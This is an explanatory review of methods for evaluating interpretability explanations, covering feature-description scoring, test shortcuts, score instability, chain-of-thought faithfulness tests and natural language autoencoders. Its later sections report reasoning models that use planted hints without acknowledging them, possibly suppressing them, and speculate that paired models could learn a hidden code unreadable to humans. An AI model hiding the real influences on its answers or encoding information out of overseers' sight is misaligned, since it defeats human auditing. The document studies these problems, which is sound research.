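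Leaving out the random texts would make things worse, because the sample would then contain no inactive texts. Weighting the sample to restore the true proportions doesn't solve the problem either, since it may contain no texts that the description wrongly includes. A better remedy is to add hard negatives, which are texts that resemble the active ones but leave the feature inactive, such as text 4. Paulo and colleagues suggest taking inactive texts from similar features, which is a way to find hard negatives automatically. OpenAI used a related idea to improve descriptions. It asked GPT-4 for possible counterexamples, measured the neuron's activations on them, and had GPT-4 revise the description, which raised the scores.

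Scores on a test with hard negatives depend on how many it includes. If the riverbank test had ten texts about financial banks instead of one, C's precision would fall from 0.75 to 0.23, even though neither C nor the feature had changed. Scores are therefore only comparable between studies that use the same mixture of texts.

The active texts should also vary in activation strength. Paulo and colleagues use 100 inactive texts and ten active texts from each tenth of the activation range, so that the test can detect descriptions that fit only the strongest activations.

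### Scores that don't need the description

The way test items are constructed can also give away the answer. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* looked for rules that score well without using the description or even the words of the text.

The clearest case comes from fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia. For the GPT-2 features in the study, the site cuts each active example down to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so the peak is on the middle token in 91.3% of cases. The marks on active examples therefore nearly always include the middle token, while the marks on inactive examples almost never do. A rule that ignores the description and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked gets a balanced accuracy of 0.979 over 500 features, compared with 0.838 for the language models that were given the descriptions.

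Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so the study reconstructed them from the program's code. Their positions on the inactive examples depend on a guess about which version ran. With random positions instead, the rule gets 0.880 and no longer clearly beats the models. A simpler rule that only counts the marks doesn't depend on the guess and gets 0.969, because inactive examples have 3.6 marks on average, compared with 1.9 on active ones.

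Newer software has different versions of the problem. EleutherAI's delphi no longer centres the examples by default, but it always marks the same position in inactive ones, and a rule based on that position scores 0.978. It also took 10 of every 50 active test examples from the set it had shown to the explainer, although test texts should be new.

Much of a simulation score can come from recognizing which sequences are active, without identifying which tokens in them matter. The study examined 400 of the GPT-2 neurons that OpenAI had published. For each neuron, the file lists the five most strongly activating sequences first. Predicting that the neuron is active throughout these five and inactive everywhere else gives an average correlation of 0.227, while GPT-4's simulator, using the descriptions, got 0.160. The simulator wasn't given the order of the sequences, so it couldn't have used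 this shortcut.

### Do the shortcuts distort the results?

The language models don't necessarily use a shortcut just because one exists. In the stored fuzzing tests, the middle-token rule gave the wrong answer on only 16 items per scorer, and the scorers mostly answered those correctly. Sixteen items are too few to show whether the scorers use the rule, and the evidence on the number of marks is unclear.

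The study scored 49 features on both the centred examples and ordinary passages, where the peak could be anywhere, to see whether the shortcuts change which features look well described. The simulator was Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers. Its average score fell from 0.478 on the centred examples to 0.331 on the ordinary passages, but the two rankings of the features had a correlation of 0.732. By criteria set in advance, the study did not show any harm to the rankings. The average may also have fallen because the ordinary passages were longer and included a different share of inactive text.

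Simulators trained on centred examples are at greater risk of learning to predict activations without using the descriptions. A small simulator trained this way scored 0.526 on features it hadn't seen. The same network trained without any descriptions scored 0.438, so most of the performance didn't require them. The simulator trained with descriptions dropped to 0.193 on ordinary passages.

A shuffled-description control tests whether a simulator uses the descriptions it is given. The evaluator pairs each feature with another feature's description and repeats the test. If the score barely changes, it can't be evidence for the descriptions. On the ordinary passages, Jev's score fell from 0.331 to 0.013 and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 0.194 to 0.019, so both were using the descriptions. Predicting activity at the same position in every passage scored at most 0.015.

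The study recommends cutting the passages at random points and reporting, next to every score, the score of the best rule that doesn't use the description. It also recommends reporting how much of a simulation score comes from finding the right tokens within a passage. For fuzzing, the marks on inactive examples should follow the same pattern as those on active ones. In theory this removes the shortcuts based on marks, but the study didn't include such a test.

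### How much the scores vary

Even a test without shortcuts can give the same feature a different score each time. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* measured this variation on sparse autoencoders for two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. The researchers aimed for about 250 features in each experiment and changed one thing at a time: the collection of texts, the random sample of active examples drawn from it, the explainer, or the wording of the description. Gemini Flash did all the scoring.

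They report the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

intraclass correlation = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

A value of 1 means that each feature gets the same score every time. Values below 0.5 count as poor. Estimates can come out slightly negative when repeated scores agree even less than chance would predict. Each cell gives the result for Pythia, then for Apertus:

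| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Random draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

A description's score should not depend on its wording, and rewording hardly changes the scores for simulation and detection. But drawing a new random sample from the same texts almost completely changes how these scores rank the features. Fuzzing scores are unstable even under rewording, which suggests that they depend on wording as well as meaning.

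The average score can stay the same while the scores of individual features change. Suppose feature X scores 0.9 on one draw and 0.3 on the next, while Y goes from 0.3 to 0.9. The average is 0.6 both times, but the better-described feature has changed. In the study, the average detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections. Yet for simulation and detection, the ten highest-scoring features on one draw overlapped with the ten highest on another about as much as two random selections would.

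Score differences between text collections are harder to interpret than differences between samples from the same collection, because a feature for program code may deserve a different score on GitHub files than on Wikipedia. But the study found poor agreement even between the Pile and C4, which are both general collections, so specialization is unlikely to explain all of the disagreement.

Papers often use such scores to rank types of sparse autoencoder. The researchers also compared these effects with the differences between types. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw accounted for 59% of the total variance and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%. For detection on Apertus, the text collection accounted for 50% and the type for 11%. A new type's slightly higher score on one draw from one collection could therefore be due to chance.

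These figures probably overstate how unstable more careful tests are. Each collection had 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens, or 320,000 tokens, while Paulo and colleagues collected activations over 10 million. Rare features have few active examples in the smaller sample, so one unusual example has a large effect. Intraclass correlation is also low when all the features are about equally well described, because there is then little lasting difference between them. The study calls its variance estimates approximate and doesn't claim they hold for other scorers or layers.

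The results for fuzzing are hard to reconcile with its correlation of 0.69 with human ratings. A score this inconsistent can't correlate that strongly with any other measure, so fuzzing was presumably more consistent in Paulo and colleagues' set-up.

The study proposes repeating the evaluation on several random draws before interpreting the scores. If the intraclass correlation is below 0.5, or the overlap between the highest-scoring features is less than twice what chance would give, the scores shouldn't be used to compare results between papers. Papers should also report the text collection, how they selected the active examples, the number of draws, the explainer's name and version, and at least one measure of stability. Comparing the wording of the descriptions doesn't show whether the scores are stable, because descriptions stayed similar even when their scores changed a great deal.

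### Three causes of a low score

A low score can result from a bad description, a weak simulator, or a feature that has no short description. The number alone doesn't show which. In this invented example, each cause lowers the riverbank score from 0.99 to about 0.7:

| Cause | Description | Predictions for texts 1 to 6 | Real activations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad description | C | 8, 8, 8, 8, 0, 0 | 8, 7, 9, 0, 0, 0 | 0.70 |
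| Weak simulator | B | 8, 8, 8, 8, 0, 0 | 8, 7, 9, 0, 0, 0 | 0.70 |
| Feature with a second trigger | B | 9, 8, 9, 1, 0, 0 | 8, 7, 9, 0, 0, 8 | 0.68 |

In the second row, the description is correct, but the simulator ignores the part about the river and predicts activation on every "bank". In the third, the simulator follows the description, but the feature also responds to weather reports.

**A weak simulator** is the easiest cause to check for, because an evaluator can give the same descriptions and texts to a stronger one. Changing only the simulator from Llama-3.1-8B to Jev multiplied the score on the ordinary passages by 1.7, to 0.331. On the 400 GPT-2 neurons, the same descriptions scored 0.125 with Llama, 0.160 with GPT-4 and 0.197 with Jev. A published score therefore depends partly on the simulator, and scores from different simulators aren't comparable. In CoSy, the image generator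 can cause the same problem, as it probably did for MILAN's description "white areas".

If a better simulator doesn't help, the description may be at fault, which can be tested by writing another one. OpenAI found that people wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 and that stronger explainers raised the average score, so some of its low scores must have been due to the descriptions. Improving the descriptions may help less for sparse autoencoder features. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet didn't score much higher than those by Llama 3.1 70B, and that both did about as well as human ones.

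Nobody can prove that **a feature has no short description**, because someone might still find one. But if several good explainers and simulators all fail, that becomes the most likely cause of the low scores. According to OpenAI, a neuron might lack a short description because it responds to many unrelated things, or to one thing that people have no word for. The first reason probably explains many of the low scores for neurons. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate such mixtures, and their features scored significantly higher than neurons when Paulo and colleagues tested both with the same method.

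Some features are hard to describe by the texts that activate them but easy to describe by their effect on what the model writes. Paulo and colleagues found one in Google's Gemma 2 9B. The texts that activated it had no simple pattern, and its description got a detection score of only 0.6, but activating it made the model write words associated with reputation.

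## Predicting decisions and the effects of interventions

A description can predict every activation of a feature without explaining how the feature affects the model's output, as with the neuron for full stops. The riverbank feature might make words such as "water" and "mud" more probable later in the text, or it might make "loan" and "interest" less probable, which would keep the model from writing about finance. To find out which, researchers have to change the feature and look at the output.

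Researchers intervene on a feature in three main ways. In ablation, they set the feature's activation to zero or to its average and measure how the output changes. In steering, they raise the activation, usually by adding the feature's direction to the model's activations, and read what the model writes. In activation patching, they copy an activation from one run of the model into another, as in the swap between the Paris and Rome sentences.

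Suppose researchers steer the feature from 0 to 8 at the word "bank" in text 4, "The bank raised its fees in March". If the model then writes about flooding, the feature promotes talk of rivers. If the model merely stops mentioning money, the second role is more likely.

Ablation also shows which inputs matter. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) switched off the neurons of an image classifier one at a time and measured the effect on its accuracy and loss over 50,000 images. On average, the 15 images that activate a neuron most strongly, the only ones MILAN uses, accounted for just 0.258% of the neuron's total impact. The top tenth of images accounted for 31% and the top half for 77%. The 15 images averaged nearly nine times the impact of an average image, but they make up only 0.03% of the 50,000. One neuron responded to snow and skiing at its highest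 activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, so a description based on the strongest images would omit the animals.

### Ablation scoring

In their 2023 neuron study, OpenAI researchers also scored descriptions by ablation. They replaced the real activations in the network with the simulator's predicted ones. If the description is good, the output should hardly change.

ablation score = 1 − (change in output with predicted activations) / (change in output with the average activation)

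A perfect description scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. OpenAI measured the change in the output probabilities, while Oikarinen and Weng measured the change in the loss.

For the riverbank feature, suppose that each unit of error in the activation changes the output by the same amount. The average activation is 4, and using it for all six texts gives a total error of 24 units. The predictions from description B, "the edge of a river", were 9, 8, 9, 1, 0 and 0. Their total error is 3, so B scores 1 − 3/24 = 0.88. Description C, "any use of the word 'bank'", has an error of 10 and scores 0.58, and description A, "banks and money", has an error of 32 and scores −0.33. (Published versions first rescale the predictions to match the size of the real activations.)

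Real scores are much lower. These are averages for one layer of the image classifier:

| Method | Simulation score | Ablation score |
|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.09 | 0.014 |
| Network Dissection | 0.12 | 0.017 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.19 | 0.022 |
| Linear Explanations, dataset labels | 0.29 | 0.043 |
| Linear Explanations, SigLIP | 0.38 | 0.073 |

Oikarinen and Weng's method, Linear Explanations, describes a neuron as a weighted list of concepts, such as 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski. Even the SigLIP version, which uses an image-and-text model to detect the concepts, recovers only about 7% of what a perfect description would. OpenAI's descriptions of language-model neurons mostly scored close to 0 on random texts.

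The two columns rank the methods in the same order, and Oikarinen and Weng found that the ablation score rises roughly with the square of the simulation score. Ablation scoring therefore adds less than its name suggests, because it gives more weight to the activations that affect the output but still only tests whether the description predicts when the feature is active. B would score 0.88 whether the feature promotes river words or suppresses financial ones.

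### Testing and describing the effect

Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested the causal claim more directly by adding an intervention mode to their observational one. This mode checks whether a neuron carries the described concept's influence on the output. If it does, copying the neuron's activation from an input with one value of the concept into an input with another should change the output to match the first value. They tried this on OpenAI's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons and found little or no causal effect, even for the descriptions that GPT-4 was most confident in. A failed swap doesn't prove a description wrong, because other neurons may carry the same information and compensate for the change.

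Another approach is to base the description on the feature's effect on the model's output. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025), Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues had a language model describe features from either the tokens that become more probable when the feature is amplified or the tokens that the target model's output layer associates most strongly with the feature's direction. They then steered the target model and checked which descriptions matched the text it wrote. Descriptions based on outputs matched better than those based on activating texts, and combining the two kinds of evidence worked best overall.

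A combined description of the riverbank feature might read "active on 'bank' at the edge of a river; makes words about water more probable". The claims about when the feature is active and how it affects the output need separate tests. A description of the Gemma feature for words about reputation would pass the second test but fail the first, because the texts that activated the feature had no clear pattern.

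### Predicting answers to changed questions

A reader can also use an explanation of one decision to predict others. If a model's explanation gives a certain reason for its answer, a reader should be able to work out what the model would answer when that reason no longer applies. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), Yanda Chen and colleagues call this counterfactual simulatability. A reader sees the original question, the model's answer and its explanation, then predicts the model's answers to changed versions of the question. Precision is the share of these predictions that match the model's actual answers. Because an explanation that applies to almost nothing can still be precise, they also measure generality, the variety of changed questions that a reader can answer from the explanation.

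The same method works for the throw-in example. The model picked B both times, and the first time it explained that throw-ins are common in football. The first row below is that real result, and the other answers are invented for a model that always picks B. B means "plausible" where the options aren't swapped.

| Changed question | Model's answer | Predicted from its explanation | Predicted from "it always picks B" |
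|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentence, options swapped | implausible | plausible | implausible |
| Another footballer takes a throw-in | plausible | plausible | plausible |
| Another footballer takes a throw-in, options swapped | implausible | plausible | implausible |
| A footballer hits a home run | plausible | implausible | plausible |
| **Precision** | | **0.25** | **1.00** |

The model's own explanation sounds better but has a precision of only 0.25, and a reader who expected sensible answers would make the same four predictions without it. To account for this, many studies subtract a baseline. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) defines simulatability as a simulator's accuracy with the explanation minus its accuracy without it. By that measure, the model's explanation adds 0 here, and the rule about option B adds 0.75.

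The scores depend heavily on the choice of changed questions. If all four had kept the original order of the options and asked about throw-ins, both explanations would have scored 1.

### Explanations that give the answer away

Many studies test the simulator only on the original question. This takes less work, but an explanation can then pass just by stating the answer. Before RORA, Peter Hase and colleagues proposed a simpler correction for this problem in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020).

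They give the simulator the explanation without the question. If the simulator can still predict the model's answer, they count the explanation as leaking. They calculate the gain in accuracy separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and average the two gains with equal weight.

Suppose that 80 of 100 explanations leak, and that the simulator gets 60% of the answers right without any explanation:

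| | Without explanation | With explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 leaking | 48 right | 80 right | 40 points |
| 20 not leaking | 12 right | 13 right | 5 points |
| All 100 | 60 right | 93 right | 33 points |

Ordinary simulatability is 33 points. The leakage-adjusted score is (40 + 5)/2 = 22.5 points, so leaking more often is no longer enough to raise an explainer's score.

The adjustment keeps explanations that leak the answer, because a good reason often points to the answer too. But the 40-point gain still makes up most of the adjusted score, and some of it may come from explanations that contain only the answer. Changing the questions is a stronger remedy, since the original answer is often wrong for the changed version.

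### Planting a hint in the prompt

In another type of test, researchers give the model a known reason to change its answer. They ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, the hint almost certainly influenced it, and a faithful explanation should say so. The score is the share of such switches in which the explanation acknowledges the hint.

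*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) introduced this design. Suggested answers and patterns in the position of the correct option systematically influenced the models' answers, but the models' step-by-step reasoning didn't mention them.

The models of 2023 wrote out their reasoning only because they were prompted to, whereas developers train reasoning models to write long reasoning before they answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used in 25% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

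Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. The rate at which they acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. Models acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency least often (35.5%), followed by hints that invited them to agree with somebody (53.9%).

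A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but in only about 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognize the hint's influence and then suppress it. But final answers are much shorter than the reasoning, which could account for part of the gap, and a keyword match doesn't show that the model named the hint as its reason. Either way, users who see only the answer usually won't learn about the hint.

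These percentages depend on who or what judges whether an explanation acknowledges a hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) ran three automatic classifiers on the same 10,276 cases, and their overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. On the hints that invite agreement, two of the classifiers had a kappa of 0.06, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Comparing rates across studies is therefore risky, even when the hints are the same.

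### Does leaving out the hint make an explanation unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests confuse unfaithful explanations with incomplete ones. A text can't include everything that influenced a computation spread over billions of weights, and leaving out one influence doesn't make the rest false. They first confirmed the usual result on three small models. At least 80% of the explanations failed the hint test for every combination of model, dataset and hint. They then ran two other tests on the explanations that failed.

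The first test replaces the whole reasoning with three dots. If the model's answer changes, the answer depended on the reasoning, and the explanation passes. In many settings, more than 20% of the failed explanations passed this test, with a maximum of 60%. The second test makes the model unlearn what a single reasoning step states and checks whether its answer changes. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the explanations that could be tested had a step that changed the answer when unlearned. This test is lenient because one such step is enough to pass, so long explanations have more chances.

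They also sampled many explanations for each question and estimated the probability that at least one of *k* explanations mentions the hint. With the professor's hint, this probability reached nearly 0.9 for Google's Gemma 3 4B at *k* = 16, so the model was evidently able to mention it. But a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its explanations would also reach 1 − 0.87¹⁶ = 0.89, and a user normally gets one explanation rather than 16. For hints in metadata or in marks beside the answers, sampling more explanations hardly raised the probability.

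The objection is right about what the hint test measures. What an explanation says can be accurate even if it omits the hint, and Zaman and Srivastava found that a hint the reasoning never mentions can still influence the answer through that reasoning. But the omission is serious for an auditor, whatever its cause, because a reader who doesn't know about the professor will mispredict the model's answer when somebody removes the professor from the prompt. This is a failure of counterfactual simulatability.

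### Faithfulness tests that disagree

The dots and the unlearning belong to a larger family of tests. Tamera Lanham and colleagues introduced the first four below in 2023.

| Test | What researchers do | Evidence of faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | cut the reasoning short | the answer changes |
| Adding mistakes | insert an error and let the model continue | the answer changes |
| Filler tokens | replace the reasoning with dots | the answer changes |
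| Paraphrasing | reword the beginning and let the model continue | the answer stays the same |
| Unlearning | make the model forget what a step states | the answer changes |
| CC-SHAP | estimate how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation | the two patterns are similar |

If all faithfulness measures captured the same property, they would mostly agree on which explanations are faithful. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) found that two such measures disagreed on 48.3% of explanations for ECQA questions, averaged over four models, which is close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses. In an average of 104 of 150 disagreements, the first measure classed the explanation as faithful and the second did not.

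Disagreement between tests doesn't show which test is wrong. To find out, Zaman and Srivastava edited a model's facts in the causal-lens study, making Rihanna a researcher in one version and a lawyer in another. Both versions answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons, so an explanation that fits one version is unfaithful to the other. A good test should give the fitting explanation the higher score.

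None of the seven tests beat the chance level of 0.50 on every task and model. Paraphrasing did best, significantly beating chance in five of eight combinations of task and model. On the Rihanna-style questions, the filler-token test scored 0.82 with a Qwen model and 0.28 with a Gemma model. No test was significantly better than chance on questions that need several steps of reasoning.

The study counts ties as failures, which explains some of the worst results. Simulatability scored between 0.005 and 0.077, far below chance, because a yes-or-no test usually gives both explanations the same score. The filler-token test with Qwen scored 0.82 on the Rihanna-style questions when it measured how much the answer's probability changed, but 0.008 when it recorded only whether the answer changed.

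Some of the edits may also have failed. Zaman and Srivastava checked them with perplexity, assuming that an edited model should assign a higher probability to the fitting explanation. This held for nearly all the Rihanna-style questions but for fewer than half of the analogy questions, so the analogy results deserve little weight. Perplexity is a legitimate way to check the edit, because the edit changes the model that computes it, but it doesn't check the model's reasoning.

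In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how training a model to score well on one faithfulness test affects its scores on others. They sampled several chains of reasoning for each question, ranked them by one test and trained three models to prefer the highest-ranked ones. Training on one of Lanham's four tests improved the score on another in 45 of 72 cases on one dataset and 51 of 72 on the other. This is more often than chance would predict, but far less often than if the tests were interchangeable.

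Two of the tests appear to conflict. After training on added mistakes, the paraphrasing score fell in 8 of 12 cases. A plausible reason is that models score well on paraphrasing when their answers stay the same after the reasoning is reworded, but score well on added mistakes when their answers respond to changes. Training on unlearning transferred more reliably, improving scores on Lanham's four tests and CC-SHAP in 47 of 55 cases. The tests therefore have something in common, but Sun and colleagues don't claim to have validated any of them.

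### Do plausible explanations tend to be more faithful?

One study did find a positive correlation. In *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024) built a faithfulness measure from activation patching. They replaced a few words in the input so that the correct answer changed, then patched in activations from the original run, one layer and one token at a time. This produced one map of the activations that mattered for the answer and another of those that mattered for the explanation. The faithfulness score is the cosine similarity of the two maps.

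Yeo and colleagues compared six versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, each with and without training for chat. GPT-4o rated the plausibility of the explanations. On both datasets where they compared plausibility with faithfulness, the models that gave more plausible explanations also gave more faithful ones, but they urge caution because the sample is so small.

The correlation could also come from general ability, since the larger and chat-trained models tended to do better on both scores. A comparison between models also doesn't show that the more plausible of two explanations by the same model is the more faithful one. And similar maps mean that the answer and the explanation depend on the same parts of the computation, but the explanation could still describe those parts incorrectly.

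The result also depends on the choice of faithfulness measure. On a task about illogical statements, CC-SHAP gave the smallest Gemma without chat training a score of 0.82, while Yeo and colleagues' own measure gave it −0.06. Both scales run from −1 to 1.

Later results are less encouraging. *LExT* (Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues, 2025) scored six models on two sets of medical questions and found that a model can be plausible on both but faithful on only one. On QPain, which is about treating pain, Gemma had the highest plausibility, 0.79, but a faithfulness of only 0.23. Llama 3 scored 0.76 for plausibility and 0.58 for faithfulness. On PubMedQA, which is about biomedical research, Gemma had the highest scores for both plausibility (0.74) and faithfulness (0.65).

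Over all six models, the published scores give correlations of 0.37 on QPain and 0.79 on PubMedQA. Neither is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, which requires a correlation above about 0.81 with six models. Shailya and colleagues also average three quite different tests into one faithfulness score. Gemma's low result on QPain is largely due to a score of 0 on one of these tests, which removes key words from the question and checks whether the model reports that it lacks information.

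Yanda Chen and colleagues compared the two properties more directly and found that the precision of explanations did not correlate with their plausibility. The evidence doesn't justify substituting a plausibility rating for a faithfulness test, although better models may well write explanations that are both more plausible and more faithful.

### States the model never reaches

An intervention is informative only if the altered model still works more or less normally. Suppose a riverbank feature's activation never exceeds 10 on any text. If researchers steer it to 50 and the model writes "river river river", they have learned only how the network behaves in a state no text produces. Setting an activation to zero can cause the same problem if the feature is normally active on all text.

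Yeo and colleagues demonstrated this with the task about illogical statements. When they added random noise to the input's internal representation, a common way to disrupt a model before patching, the model gave the two possible answers similar probabilities, as if it could no longer do the task. When they replaced the decisive words with ordinary words, the model switched to the other answer, as it should. Patching after noise might therefore identify the activations that repair the damage rather than those that normally produce the answer.

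Tests that alter the reasoning have this weakness too. Early answering can cut a sentence in half, and the filler test replaces the reasoning with dots. The answer may change because the text looks strange, whether or not the model used the original reasoning. Small, natural changes reduce this risk. It also helps to compare their effects with those of an equally large change that shouldn't matter, such as steering along a random direction.

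### Right predictions from the wrong mechanism

An explanation can predict a model's behaviour well and still be wrong about how the model produces it. One task in the causal-lens study asks how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. A normal model counts the grape and the kiwifruit and answers 2. Zaman and Srivastava edited another version to treat the countertop as a fruit and the grape as furniture, and the right answer for that version is also 2. The explanation "it counts the grape and the kiwifruit" predicts both answers but is correct only for the normal model.

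In this case a better question, such as whether a grape is a fruit, would separate the two. But different mechanisms could produce the same answers to every question anyone asks. A model might add up the fruits one by one, for example, or recall the total for a familiar list. To tell such mechanisms apart, researchers have to intervene inside the model, for instance by patching the activation that is supposed to hold the running count and checking whether the total changes by the right amount.

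## Reconstructing an activation from its explanation

Nearly every test so far needs a second case, such as a new text or a changed question, but a description of a single activation often has none. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, avoid this need. One model describes the activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the result is close to the original, the description must have carried a good deal of information about it. The description can still be false, as several later studies of these systems show.

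### Training the two models

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after compressing it into a limited code. In an NLA, the code is a few hundred tokens of English. The round trip has four steps:

1. The target model reads a text, and researchers record its activation *h* at one token and one layer. They scale *h* to a length of 1.
2. The verbalizer, a copy of the target, receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector. The activation takes the place of one token in the prompt, so it enters the network as a word would. The verbalizer writes four or five short snippets.
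3. The reconstructor, a copy of the target that stops at the layer *h* came from, reads the snippets but not the original text. It outputs an estimate *ĥ* of the activation.
4. The error is the squared distance between the two, ‖h − ĥ‖².

Plain copies of the target can't do this, because the verbalizer has never received a late-layer activation in place of a word and writes nonsense when given one. Training therefore begins with a warm start. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize each one, listing the features a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. Claude was given only the text, so its summaries are guesses about the target's internal state. They have the usual weaknesses of reference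 explanations, and the researchers acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases.

The second stage uses reinforcement learning and needs no summaries. The verbalizer writes descriptions of an activation, and training makes the ones with a low reconstruction error more probable. The reconstructor also keeps learning to predict the real activations from the new descriptions, using regression.

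Nothing in this objective requires readable text. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs ended in garbled text even though reconstruction was improving. To prevent this, the training objective includes a penalty called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the verbalizer with its own warm-started version:

penalty = average of [log p(z | h) − log p₀(z | h)]

Here *z* is a description the verbalizer has just written, and *p* and *p₀* are the probabilities that the current and warm-started verbalizers give it. If log *p* is −60 nats and log *p₀* is −90 nats, the description adds 30 nats to the average. The penalty discourages strange wording, which likelihood can detect. But *p₀* comes from Claude's guesses, so a false description in the usual style gets no extra penalty.

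### Fraction of variance explained

The squared error is hard to interpret by itself, so researchers compare it with the error of always guessing the average activation, *h̄*:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than predicting the average activation and 1 if it is perfect. In an invented example, activations have only two entries, one for rivers and one for money, and are not scaled to length 1. The average of the three activations below is (3, 2).

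| Text | Activation | Reconstruction | Squared error | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, riverbank | (8, 0) | (7, 1) | 2 | 29 |
| 4, financial bank | (0, 6) | (2, 5) | 5 | 25 |
| 6, weather | (1, 0) | (3, 1) | 5 | 8 |
| **Total** | | | **12** | **62** |

The FVE is 1 − 12/62 = 0.81. Suppose the description of text 4 was "a bank in Leeds raises its fees". The text doesn't mention Leeds, but neither entry of the activation depends on the city. If the reconstructor outputs (2, 5) whether or not the description mentions Leeds, the invented detail has no effect on the score.

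After the warm start, the FVE is typically around 0.3 to 0.4. By the end of training, it reached 0.6 to 0.8 for the NLAs of three Claude models, Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. It grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain takes much longer than the last. An informal forum post, *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, reports 0.712 for publicly released models on texts held out from training.

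The FVE is calculated over a set of activations, so an NLA with an FVE of 0.7 can still write some very poor explanations. It is also a doubtful way to rank NLAs for different target models. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than the NLAs for the two Haiku models throughout training, yet it did best on four of five tests of what the explanations contained.

### Informative, well written and true

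Those five tests use cases where the researchers could anticipate what an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation that the conversation makes clear. A grader checks whether the explanation reveals that information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tracked the quality of the writing and the share of false claims about the input text.

| Property | Change during reinforcement learning |
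|---|---|
| Reconstruction | rose, from about 0.3–0.4 to 0.6–0.8 |
| Scores on tests with known answers | rose for all three models |
| Writing quality | fell steadily |
| Rate of false claims about the input | substantial, and roughly flat |

The explanations became less fluent during training but more informative, so fluency was a misleading measure of their quality. Their test scores rose, but this did not mean they had become more accurate, because they contained false claims about as often as before.

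Some of the gains were small, such as the rise from 83% to 86% for Opus 4.6 on a classification test. A language model given the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so the tests can compare stages of training but can't show that the explanations reveal anything the text doesn't. The decline in writing quality may be partly avoidable, since removing a logarithm from the reward gave much better writing at the same FVE in informal experiments.

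### Which claims are more reliable

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split the explanations into claims and check each against the input text. Claims about the theme were true more often than claims about details. Most false claims were related to the text. For example, the explanation of a passage about a dynasty referred to a king who wasn't in it. Claims that recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true.

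In principle, the reconstructor could help find the false claims, because deleting a claim that doesn't reflect the activation should make little difference to the reconstruction. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time, the reconstruction error rose more for true claims than for false ones, and more for false claims related to the text than for unrelated ones. Both trends held on average but were noisy within single texts, so the researchers call the reconstructor a weak verifier of individual claims.

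The result for related false claims also suggests why training doesn't remove them. If deleting a false claim raises the reconstruction error, the reward favours keeping it. For example, naming a king who isn't in the text can still move the reconstruction towards the right dynasty. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld similarly argue that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the activation, and that true claims do better only because they are usually the closest. They cite the flat rate of false claims as evidence that reconstruction gives the verbalizer no real incentive to be accurate.

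### Rewording the explanation

The reconstructor might also rely on a hidden code. Since the two models train together, they could learn to use a certain word order or synonym to encode information that a human reader would not recognize. Paraphrasing an explanation should destroy such a code and lower the FVE.

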